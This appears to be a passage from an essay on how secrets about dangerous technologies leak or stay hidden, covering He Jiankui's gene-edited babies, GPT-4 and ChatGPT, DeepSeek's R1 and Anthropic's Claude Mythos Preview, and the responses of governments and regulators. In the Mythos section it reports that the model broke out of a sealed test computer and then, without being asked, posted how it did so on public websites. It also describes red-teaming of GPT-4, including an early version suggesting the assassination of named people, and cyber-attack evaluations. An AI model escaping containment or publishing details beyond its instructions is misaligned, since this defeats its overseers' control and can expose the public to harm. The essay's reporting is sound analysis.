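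Those who knew about the pregnancy did not have this excuse. Bill Efcavitch, who sat on the advisory board of one of He Jiankui's companies, told Cohen he had secretly hoped it would fail. Yu Jun, a Chinese geneticist who was in the room during a consent meeting, said he pays little attention to what is not his business. Some insiders also had commercial ties. Deem owned a small stake in two of the companies, and Steve Lombardi, a consultant, had been looking for investors in a business offering genetic treatment to medical tourists.

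*How Should Science Respond to CRISPR'd Babies?* (Greely, 2019) gives reasons for not reporting a colleague that would apply to almost any scientist. Researchers expect colleagues to keep unpublished work confidential so that competitors cannot copy it. Someone who reports a colleague will probably lose the relationship and may face a lawsuit, and others may avoid him as an informer. There was also nobody obvious to tell. Porteus, a professor at Stanford, had considered reporting the plan but did not know where to go, and he had no authority over a university in Shenzhen. Legal protection for whistleblowers, which some people want for staff at AI companies, would remove the fear of punishment, but an outsider would still not know whom to call.

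Chen, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Making sense of it all*, judge the insiders more severely. They accept that speaking out could have harmed the insiders, but argue that scientists have a professional duty to report serious misconduct regardless. They also hold the insiders partly responsible for the experiment, because publicity stopped it at once and earlier publicity would almost certainly have stopped it sooner. An insider who went to the press would probably have had that effect, but a private warning to a Chinese official might have achieved much less.

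The case counts against the expectation that a secret will leak once enough people know it. Most Manhattan Project workers did not know what they were making, but these insiders knew or suspected the essential fact and mostly disapproved, and many lived in free countries. Not all of them knew from the start, but the trial stayed hidden for about 20 months after recruitment began in March 2017, and at least seven people knew of the pregnancy for seven months.

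### How the story came out

Stanford Law School dates the successful transfer of two edited embryos to late March or early April 2018, and the birth of twin girls to October. He Jiankui wanted to announce the births around 20 November. Ferrell preferred to wait until a month or two after an international meeting on gene editing in Hong Kong, so that a scientific paper and an exclusive Associated Press story could appear together. The agency had been talking to the team for at least seven weeks, so some journalists were also keeping the secret.

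The plan failed because He Jiankui entered the trial in an official, publicly readable Chinese registry on 8 November, without telling Ferrell. Antonio Regalado of *MIT Technology Review* found the entry and published a story early on 26 November in China (25 November in the United States). The Associated Press then released its own story, and He Jiankui disclosed the births in five videos within hours of Regalado's report.

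The public learned of the twins' births after about a month, much sooner than it had learned of Dolly's. The claim that such things cannot stay secret still fails here, because nobody outside the group involved had any chance to object before the girls were born. A third child was born later, from a pregnancy that had begun before the news broke.

### China's response and the world's

The first official reaction was pride. The website of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, called the births a historical breakthrough, then deleted the article when the condemnation began. *The trust game* (Braun and Meacham, 2019) reports that 122 Chinese scientists signed a statement calling the affair a major blow to the country's reputation. On 29 November, three days after the story broke, the government ordered the team to stop.

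In January 2019 investigators in Guangdong province accused He Jiankui of forging ethics papers. They also accused him of sending other people to take blood tests in place of volunteers with HIV, whom the rules barred from fertility treatment. They released no proof, and he had not publicly admitted wrongdoing. On 30 December a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. Two collaborators received lighter sentences.

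The court convicted all three of practising medicine illegally, because China had no law against making gene-edited babies. A 2003 government guideline forbade implanting altered embryos but was not binding. China has since changed its Civil Code and Criminal Law to prohibit this, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025). The criminal provision took effect in March 2021.

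The World Health Organization (WHO) set up an 18-member advisory committee in 2018 and published non-binding recommendations in 2021 on how governments should oversee gene editing. Scientists disagreed about whether to go further. Eric Lander, Emmanuelle Charpentier and others called for a moratorium on gene-edited babies. Greely thought this was partly political theatre, because several scientific bodies had already said that nobody should make such babies until certain conditions were met. Greely wanted scientists to say plainly that society must agree first. The organisers of the Hong Kong meeting had instead condemned the experiment and, in the same statement, proposed defining a path towards proper trials.

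### Why restraint was possible

| | Recombinant DNA | Dolly | Gene-edited babies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before the public could know | A few months | Nearly 8 months | About 1 month after the birth, 20 after recruitment began |
| First national measure | NIH guidelines, 2 years after the 1974 letter | American funding ban, 9 days after the news | Chinese order to stop, 3 days after the news |
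| Binding rules | City ordinance in Cambridge, 1977 | European protocol, in force after 4 years | Chinese criminal law, after a little over 2 years |
| International result | Scientists' meeting, no treaty | UNESCO declaration after 9 months, divided UN vote after 8 years | WHO recommendations after less than 3 years |

National governments acted faster than international bodies except on genetic engineering, where scientists had stopped the riskiest work before any government asked them to. In all three cases governments did more than express alarm, though none led to a worldwide treaty. The cases therefore support the claim that governments react strongly, but only in a modest sense.

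In 1974 restraint was workable partly because few laboratories could do the experiments, and most of them depended on the NIH for money. This was no longer true in 2018, because CRISPR is cheap and easy to use and He Jiankui had his own companies. By then restraint relied on agreement about what was right, which most scientists respected but He Jiankui did not. The penalties for breaking such an agreement were also uncertain. Martin Cline lost grants and positions after trying gene therapy on two patients without his university's approval in 1980. Robert Edwards was widely denounced when he announced the first test-tube baby in 1978, but later won a Nobel Prize. In his ethics application, He Jiankui mentioned that prize and predicted that his own work would be an even greater achievement.

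Researchers and companies also gave up little by accepting these limits. The pause of 1974 lasted about seven months and did not affect most biology research. Bans on human cloning still let Roslin's commercial partner use the method to breed sheep whose milk contained medicines, and nobody had a profitable business in gene-edited babies. When researchers did see value in a technique, as with cloning embryos for medicine, governments could not agree on a ban.

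Moral agreement has also lasted so far. A 2020 survey of 96 countries, which Zou and colleagues cite, found that 70 had policies against gene-edited babies and none permitted them. Scientists may not want to keep the rule for ever. In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, moved research on making such babies from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted".

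## ChatGPT and DeepSeek, 2022 to 2025

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI, a San Francisco company controlled by a non-profit board, released ChatGPT, a free online chatbot. It was built on a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Little about ChatGPT was secret, since software developers had been paying to use similar OpenAI models for months. OpenAI had also already built a better model, GPT-4, and dozens of outsiders had tried it. ChatGPT still surprised governments. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised them again in January 2025, although DeepSeek had published a description of most of the groundwork a month earlier.

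### Who saw GPT-4 early

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the system card in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), and released it on 14 March 2023, so the concealment time for the public was about seven months. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI spent about six months tuning the model for safety and ease of use, so much of the delay was ordinary preparation.

In August 2022 OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour, a practice called red teaming. More than 50 eventually helped, in fields from cybersecurity to nuclear risk. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not yet.

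Some people outside the testing programme also saw the model. In mid-2022 Bill Gates challenged OpenAI to build an AI that could pass an advanced school biology exam, which he expected to take two or three years. That September he watched the model get 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right, according to his essay *The Age of AI has Begun* (2023), republished by SHRM.

Nathan Labenz, whose company was an OpenAI customer, was emailed access to the model one evening in August. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, he writes that he called it a paradigm shift within hours, while OpenAI's staff seemed unsure what they had. They told him that earlier models had not been good enough for much office work and that this one might not be either. If his account is right, OpenAI had the capability for some time before understanding its importance.

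Labenz joined the red team and tested GPT-4 for two months. The early version did almost anything he asked. When he posed as an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named them. He asked what conditions the model had to meet before release, and OpenAI would not tell him. His friends in AI safety research had heard rumours about GPT-4 but no credible summary of its abilities, so those abilities were what Pozen calls a shallow secret to them.

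They advised him to speak to OpenAI's board, which had the power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. The director he reached had seen a demonstration but had never used the model. OpenAI removed him from the red team after another tester told the company about his conversations. He considered going to a newspaper or a member of Congress but decided against it. He told the story only in November 2023, partly because he worried about damaging his relationship with OpenAI. Some of the scientists who kept quiet about the gene-edited babies had similar motives.

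This account is one man's recollection. He remembers about 30 testers, but there were more than 50 according to the system card, perhaps because others joined later. The card does support his dates and his description of how readily the early model helped with harmful requests.

The public also used GPT-4 before it knew the model existed. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, put GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in February 2023 but confirmed this only in March. When OpenAI announced GPT-4, it reported that the model scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, had scored in the bottom 10%. But it withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and compute, citing competition and safety.

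### What OpenAI's board knew

Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, said in 2024 that "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She repeated this in testimony that a jury heard in May 2026 (Daily Journal, 2026, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*). The case was Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit mission. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*).

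Neither witness is neutral. Toner had voted to dismiss Altman, and Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. OpenAI's current chair, Bret Taylor, told reporters in 2024 that he was disappointed Toner kept returning to these issues, according to Silicon UK. But both women agree on the main point. Altman may have thought the launch too minor to mention, since ChatGPT ran on an older model and OpenAI presented it as a research preview.

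The board also had trouble learning about GPT-4. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, says that Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three contentious additions to the model. Toner later found that the committee had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. Because the board sometimes knew less than a customer, it would have been an unreliable source of warnings for a government.

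### The measures of 2023

ChatGPT became popular very quickly, and GPT-4 made clear that the technology was still improving. In late March 2023 hundreds of researchers, executives and others signed an open letter asking developers to stop work on anything more powerful than GPT-4, as Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things*, describes. No leading developer stopped. Governments did rather more:

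| Reaction | Date | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Italian block on ChatGPT | 30 March 2023 | Ended after four weeks |
| US Senate hearing | 16 May 2023 | No licensing law followed |
| Chinese interim measures | In force 15 August 2023 | Kept and extended |
| US executive order | 30 October 2023 | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
| Bletchley summit | 1–2 November 2023 | Summits continue, with less attention to danger |
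| EU rules on general-purpose AI | Agreed December 2023 | Applied since August 2025, while other parts of the law face delays |

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The order followed "vast media coverage" of ChatGPT, according to *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing activities* (Liguori and Foco, 2023). Ten days before the order, a data breach had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI switched ChatGPT off in Italy the day after the order. An internet monitoring group quoted by Courthouse News called it the first time a democracy had restricted a mainstream AI platform nationwide. The Garante offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met its demands by 30 April, according to its *ChatGPT* notice, and the service returned on 28 April.

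In December 2024 the Garante announced a fine of €15 million, partly because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) called it the first fine for generative AI under the EU's privacy law. A Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, and the decision is no longer on the regulator's website, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The court ruled only that the Garante lacked jurisdiction and did not examine the alleged violations, as the law firm ADVANT Nctm explains in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order on OpenAI?* (2026).

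Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models, but Congress has not passed such a law. The Mendocino Voice reports that at the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer challenged Altman's statement in the same testimony that he held no equity in OpenAI, because Altman had not disclosed an indirect interest.

China's rules were binding from the start. Companies offering generative AI to the public must keep its output within the limits of Chinese censorship, and those whose services could sway public opinion must also pass a security assessment. But the rules exempt systems not offered to the public in China, so they would not reveal a powerful model that its developer kept for itself.

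President Joe Biden's executive order required developers to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and to share the results of red teaming. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes the order's definition of red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI ...". The rule meant officials could learn about a future model while it was still out of public view, as GPT-4 had been for months. President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, which ended the federal duty to report red-teaming results. The testing itself did not depend on the order, since OpenAI had been using outside testers since 2022, before any rule required it.

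Britain invited governments and companies to a summit at Bletchley Park, where the United States, China, the EU and 26 other countries signed a non-binding declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most advanced AI. The plan for the *International AI Safety Report*, which is still published, also came out of the summit. Britain also created an institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, that still tests frontier models. At the next full summit, in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement.

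The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021 with no specific rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers were already discussing such rules when ChatGPT made the matter urgent. Developers must now document their general-purpose models, and must normally also assess and reduce serious risks from any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In July 2026 the EU postponed the act's separate duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

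### What DeepSeek had already published

On the day Trump revoked Biden's order, DeepSeek, a Chinese company funded by a hedge fund, released a model called R1. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long chain of working before it answers. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then among the best reasoning models, on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek let anyone download R1 and offered it in a free app.

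Attentive readers could have anticipated R1 from what DeepSeek had already made public. DeepSeek put a preview of R1 online on 20 November 2024. On 25 December it posted the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of V3, the general model on which it built R1, without any explanation. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), published a day later, described the design in detail. It also disclosed that V3 had learned some of its reasoning from "the DeepSeek-R1 series of models", as Simon Willison pointed out in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*.

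The same paper estimated V3's training cost at $5,576,000, the figure that later alarmed investors. DeepSeek had used 2,788,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's H800 chip, a version of the H100 made for China, at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which V3 outperformed, had taken about eleven times as many chip-hours. Specialists noticed at once. On 26 December Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote that DeepSeek was "making it look easy" on "a joke of a budget", in a post that Maginative reprinted.

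Investors reacted 32 days later, on 27 January 2025, when Nvidia lost more than half a trillion dollars of its market value. *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* (Lyons, 2025) attributes much of the panic to an inconspicuous table of costs in the V3 paper.

The paper's timing helped delay the reaction. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* notes that V3 came out when most people in Western AI were on holiday. *How DeepSeek Did It* reports that some observers also doubted DeepSeek's figures. Probably more important, the news came in a technical report that only specialists could use. A fund manager had little reason to read it or to know how many chip-hours were normal. People needed no such knowledge to use the R1 app, and by 27 January it was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. ChatGPT had likewise made an existing capability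 obvious by giving it a simple chat window.

When investors did notice the figure, many misread it. It covered only the final training run, not the earlier experiments, the staff or the purchase of the chips, so it couldn't fairly be compared with the more than $100 million that Altman had said GPT-4 cost. Investors also assumed that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips, but lower costs can lead companies to train and run more models. By July Nvidia was worth more than it had been before the fall.

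Rules based on compute would not have picked out V3 either. A common estimate of a model's training compute is six operations for each parameter (adjustable number) in use and each token (word or part of a word) of training text. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That much training compute is about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the one in Biden's order. The European Commission can also designate a model below its threshold as risky, but someone would first have to recognise what the model could do.

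### Privacy, rivalry and chips

The Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data on 30 January 2025, three days after the market fell. Taiwan and Australia soon banned DeepSeek from government systems, mainly because they feared that China could obtain the data. South Korea stopped new downloads of the app in February and allowed them again in April, after the company changed its privacy practices. These orders did little to contain the capability, because anyone who had downloaded R1's weights could run the model without sending data to China.

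Regulators used privacy law because it let data protection authorities act within days, whereas hardly any official had the power to withdraw a model for being too capable. R1 also gave them little new to fear, since o1 was already on sale. People were surprised that a Chinese company had caught up so cheaply, which is why some compared R1's release to Sputnik. Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. Neither OpenAI nor DeepSeek had said that its model was too dangerous for the public, as Anthropic would say of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

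The argument in Washington was mostly about chips. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower connections between chips and stayed within the limits until the government tightened them a year later. Critics said R1 proved that the controls had failed and had even pushed Chinese engineers to be more efficient. Supporters, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that DeepSeek had relied largely on chips it acquired before the rules covered them, and that tighter controls would hold it back later. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report is consistent with both views, because it describes what DeepSeek achieved with H800s but not what it could have done with better chips or with no advanced chips.

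The policy then changed direction more than once. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with the newer rules. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in December Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200.

### Why some measures lasted

A regulator or a president can act alone and quickly, but a court or the next president can undo the decision just as fast. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI took effect more than two years after ChatGPT's launch, and its governments and parliament had to pass another law to postpone other parts of the AI Act. China's government could have dropped its rules at any time, but they served its existing aim of controlling what people read.

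Many of the early measures were also broad. Biden's order dealt with biological weapons, discrimination, jobs and visas for skilled workers, so people who disliked any one part had a reason to oppose the whole order. The British institute had a narrower task and its own staff and budget, which may be why it kept testing models after the government that created it lost power in 2024.

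## Claude Mythos Preview, 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. The model could find unknown flaws in software and write programs that exploited them, with little or no human help. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access so that they could repair important software before other developers built similar models. The company itself described the capability as dangerous, and governments on four continents took notice within weeks.

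### From first use to announcement

Anthropic's staff saw signs during training that the model would be unusually capable. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), they spent 24 hours checking how it behaved, in case it damaged the company's systems, before wider internal use began on 24 February. They had never done this with an earlier model.

American officials heard about Mythos before the public did. On 29 March Axios reported that Anthropic was privately warning senior officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. On 10 April Fortune (2026), citing Axios, wrote that the company had given such warnings at least a month earlier, which means by about 10 March. Anthropic later confirmed that it had briefed the Trump administration, according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026).

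The public learned about Mythos through a mistake. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 26 March that the company had left close to 3,000 unpublished files publicly searchable. Anthropic's blog software made uploaded files public by default. Two security researchers had separately found the files, which included a draft announcement of Mythos. The draft described the model as far ahead of any other in cybersecurity and said it posed unprecedented risks. Anthropic removed public access to the files when Fortune told it about the leak, blamed "human error" and confirmed that some customers were already testing the model.

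This leak is weaker evidence that secrets get out than it may seem, because the file was a draft announcement, complete with headings and a publication date, that Anthropic intended to publish. A company trying to hide a model would not have put such a draft on its blog's servers. As with Dolly, the accident mainly brought a planned announcement forward, in this case by 12 days.

Mythos itself was another possible source of leaks. In one test, researchers told an early version to try to break out of a sealed computer and send a message to the person running the test. It succeeded, then, without being asked, posted details of how it had done so on several obscure but public websites. A developer that wants to hide a capable AI agent therefore has to guard against disclosures by the agent as well as by its staff.

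Counted from 24 February, the concealment times are short:

| Group | When it learned | Concealment time |
|---|---|---|
| Senior US officials | By about 10 March according to Fortune, and by 29 March at the latest | About 2 weeks or less, and at most 33 days |
| The public, that the model existed and worried its developer | 26 March, by leak | 30 days |
| The public, in detail | 7 April, by disclosure | 42 days |

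Staff discovered through testing how good the model was at hacking, so disclosure probably came less than 42 days later. The public had waited about seven months with GPT-4.

Rival companies may also have known about Mythos before the public did. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the programme for sharing the model, lists Google and Microsoft among the first partners and says that many partners had been using it for several weeks.

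Outsiders also had some warning that a model like this was coming, and only the size of the advance was secret. In its analysis of Mythos, the Council on Foreign Relations cited the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's observation at the end of 2025 that advanced AI systems were finding large numbers of unknown flaws. In February 2026 OpenAI classed one of its models as highly capable in cybersecurity for the first time.

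### How dangerous the model was

Anthropic said that Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Anthropic reported the flaws to the software's maintainers, but 99 percent of the flaws were still unfixed in April, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*.

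Anthropic disclosed the capability but kept its most dangerous results secret, because publishing unrepaired flaws would have helped criminals. Outsiders therefore had to take most of the claim on trust. As a partial remedy, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash for many of the flaws. A hash is a short code computed from a document that does not reveal the document's contents. Once a flaw has been repaired and Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had the details in April.

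Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model before its release and published its own findings in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In some tests, a model had to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded 73 percent of the time on the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, a task it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

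These networks were easier targets than most real ones because they had no active defenders, they lacked common security tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended company networks once it had access, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. Mythos also failed to complete a second simulation involving industrial equipment. Other outside testers, whose results appear in the system card, found that the model could not find a new way out of a properly configured and updated test computer.

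Some of these limits had been overcome by May, when the institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of Mythos Preview had beaten the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. Anthropic had improved the model without changing its name, so anyone relying on the April results would have underestimated it. Even after a developer announces a model, the public can have an outdated idea of what it can do.

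Anthropic's lead over its competitors was brief. On 30 April the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed the company network. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gives its score as 2 out of 10, though the institute's later report gives 3. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute thinks such skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. Anthropic has said it did not specifically train Mythos to hack. If so, a developer can produce a dangerous capability without trying to, and its competitors will probably do the same soon afterwards.

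### The bank meeting

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of some of the largest American banks at the Treasury to make sure the banks knew about the risk and were taking precautions. The executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs were all summoned at short notice, but many were already in Washington for another event.

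The government did not announce the meeting, but unnamed people told reporters about it, and Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) had made it public by 10 April. The meeting stayed secret for at most three days, a tenth of the time the public had gone without hearing of the model.

That Friday Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said on television that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had presented the decision as its own, and according to the system card, its safety policy did not require it to withhold Mythos. Both accounts could be true, but they leave it unclear who would have decided if the company and the government had disagreed.

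Some officials who raised the alarm about the model could not use it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that the National Security Agency had access and that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was reportedly testing the model. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps power plants, banks and other essential services defend themselves, had been briefed but had no access, and it had recently lost more than a third of its staff. The Federal Reserve went without access for at least three months after warning the banks, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026).

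The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the two were fighting in court. Some officials regarded Anthropic's leaders as "woke doomsters", in the words of Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Civilian departments still negotiated for access to the model, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei held talks with Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

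### Reactions in other countries

Financial regulators outside the United States were also among the first to react. The Bank of Canada met the country's main banks on 10 April. In Britain, the Bank of England and other regulators urgently consulted the National Cyber Security Centre and planned to brief banks, insurers and exchanges within two weeks, according to Bug's *Uzbuna među europskim i svjetskim regulatorima zbog Anthropica*, a Croatian survey of the response. South Korea's Financial Services Commission called an emergency meeting with security chiefs from banks and insurers. Australian regulators said they were watching developments. Christian Sewing, the head of Deutsche Bank, said the model was no cause for panic but something for banks to consider in their daily risk management.

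Financial regulators had good reasons to move first. A successful attack on one large bank can spread to others, and regulators already had the authority to summon bankers, much as Italy's data protection authority had been able to act immediately against ChatGPT.

Regulators and policymakers repeatedly warned about Mythos at the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in Washington. The IMF warned that new AI models could turn cyber risks into a "macro-financial shock". Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the G20 countries. Anthropic agreed at his request to brief leading finance ministries and central banks on the weaknesses Mythos had found, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic to brief global financial regulators on cyber flaws*.

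Most of these governments wanted to use Mythos to find their own weaknesses, and few asked for a ban. European Union officials met Anthropic to discuss the risks and planned further talks. At the time, the company had not made the model fully available to organisations outside the United States. Antena 3's *Băncile europene ar putea primi acces la Mythos* reports that Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, called for all institutions to have the model, both for fair competition and to prevent misuse. On 16 April Anthropic said that British banks would get access within a week, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ready to Offer Mythos to British Banks* (2026). Banks elsewhere in Europe also expected access.

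Anthropic and the American government therefore controlled who could prepare. By May the White House had asked the company to hold off on distributing Mythos more widely. On 2 June the company announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations, after working with the government and others. A foreign central bank could know everything public about Mythos and still be unable to use it to test its country's systems.

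### What lasted

The Trump administration had largely avoided regulating AI, but Mythos seems to have helped change its approach. In May CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. It had signed similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* notes that developers often remove safeguards from the models they hand over, so that evaluators can assess how dangerous the models could be.

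In June President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary programme in which companies could give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. The order stressed the importance of not burdening innovation.

Ten days later the administration took a much harsher step by ordering Anthropic to keep two new models from foreign nationals. The models were two forms of a successor to Mythos Preview that the company had just released, Fable 5 for the public, with safeguards, and Mythos 5 for trusted partners. *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order* (Crosman, 2026) reports that officials were worried about jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) and that Anthropic considered the risk minimal. The company switched both models off. According to Defense One (2026), the order did not cover Mythos Preview,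 the model that had first caused alarm.

Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) attributes the clash partly to personalities and partly to a government struggling to keep up with the technology. Its sources described the directive as a blunt instrument used in haste. The directive was short-lived. By 28 June the government had let Anthropic restore some access to Mythos 5. On 1 July, Crosman's *Anthropic is restoring Fable 5, but questions linger* (2026) reported that Fable 5 was returning with extra safeguards. If a request set off its security controls, an older model would answer instead.

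The voluntary programme has lasted longer, but its rules are secret. Officials finished them by the 1 August deadline and invited companies to discuss them. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not say what the rules contained, who had seen them or when companies would start using them. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the rules were still unpublished. A coalition of groups from the left and right had called for their release. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that officials had shown the rules to few developers of open-source models.

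A columnist at Semafor compared the arrangement to a secret method of approving medicines, which would not inspire confidence. But he also defended some secrecy. He argued that nobody can yet certify that an AI model is safe, so the programme's practical purpose is to give the government a head start on new capabilities, and the government would want to keep what it learns about attack and defence private. This is a reasonable case for hiding the test results but a weaker one for hiding the rules, because a company or a voter could know which models the government examines, and for how long, without learning about any particular flaw.

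The programme may even keep dangerous capabilities secret from the public for longer, because a company that gives the government 30 days to examine a finished model has a reason to wait before announcing it. Officials would hear about such capabilities earlier and more reliably than they did in March.

Six months after the announcement, Anthropic also still controlled which defenders could use its strongest tools. On 6 October it expanded a programme under which security professionals can apply to use its most capable models with fewer restrictions, at one of three levels of access. Members of Project Glasswing will move into this programme.

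The United States went no further than domestic measures. The executive order imposed no duties on developers, and the only measure that bound a company was in full force for less than three weeks. Other governments mostly expressed alarm without taking action.

### Whether the alarm served Anthropic

A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also telling customers how powerful the product is. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* described the programme as Anthropic's "most concrete enterprise moat, and its IPO story", meaning that the programme tied large customers to the company and would help it sell shares to the public. Shortly before expanding the programme, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and filed draft papers for a share offering. The files that leaked in March included plans for a retreat at an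 English country house, where the heads of European companies would try unreleased Claude capabilities.

Withholding the model also cost Anthropic less than it might seem. According to the leaked draft, Mythos was expensive to run and not ready for general release. The company promised its partners up to $100 million in free use, a small sum beside $65 billion, and planned to charge them afterwards.

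Sceptics can also cite GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI at first withheld in 2019 and that turned out to be harmless. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos* that the comparison fails because OpenAI withheld GPT-2 as a general precaution, whereas Mythos had already found specific flaws in widely used software.

The independent tests support him on the main point. The AI Security Institute, which doesn't sell AI models, found that Mythos was a clear advance over earlier ones. The American government was fighting Anthropic in court and had even less reason to promote it, yet its agencies tested the model and sought more access. GPT-5.5's results show that the danger was more than Anthropic's publicity, but they also weaken the leaked draft's suggestion that Mythos was far ahead of all other models.

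But the tests do not support every impression the announcement gave. They show that Mythos could defeat weak networks, but do not establish that it could break into any bank. Scientific American's judgement that the danger was real but more limited than Anthropic had implied seems about right. The figures for the number of flaws also come largely from Anthropic, including its claim that partners had found more than 10,000 by June. However, the company did report disappointing results in its system card. Staff had made several early claims that Mythos had achieved major research advances on its own, but each advance turned out to be smaller or less independent than they first thought.

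Anthropic probably had both motives, since a dangerous model can be good for business. A more serious objection is that Anthropic was the one deciding who could use the model. Some security experts and open-source developers argued that releasing Mythos to everyone would be safer, because all defenders could use it, rather than only Anthropic's chosen partners. Others might reply that criminals would have had it on the same day, when nearly all the flaws were still unfixed. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that, whatever the right answer, it was striking how much depended on a few private actors "who aren't accountable to the public".

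### A secret its owner did not want to keep

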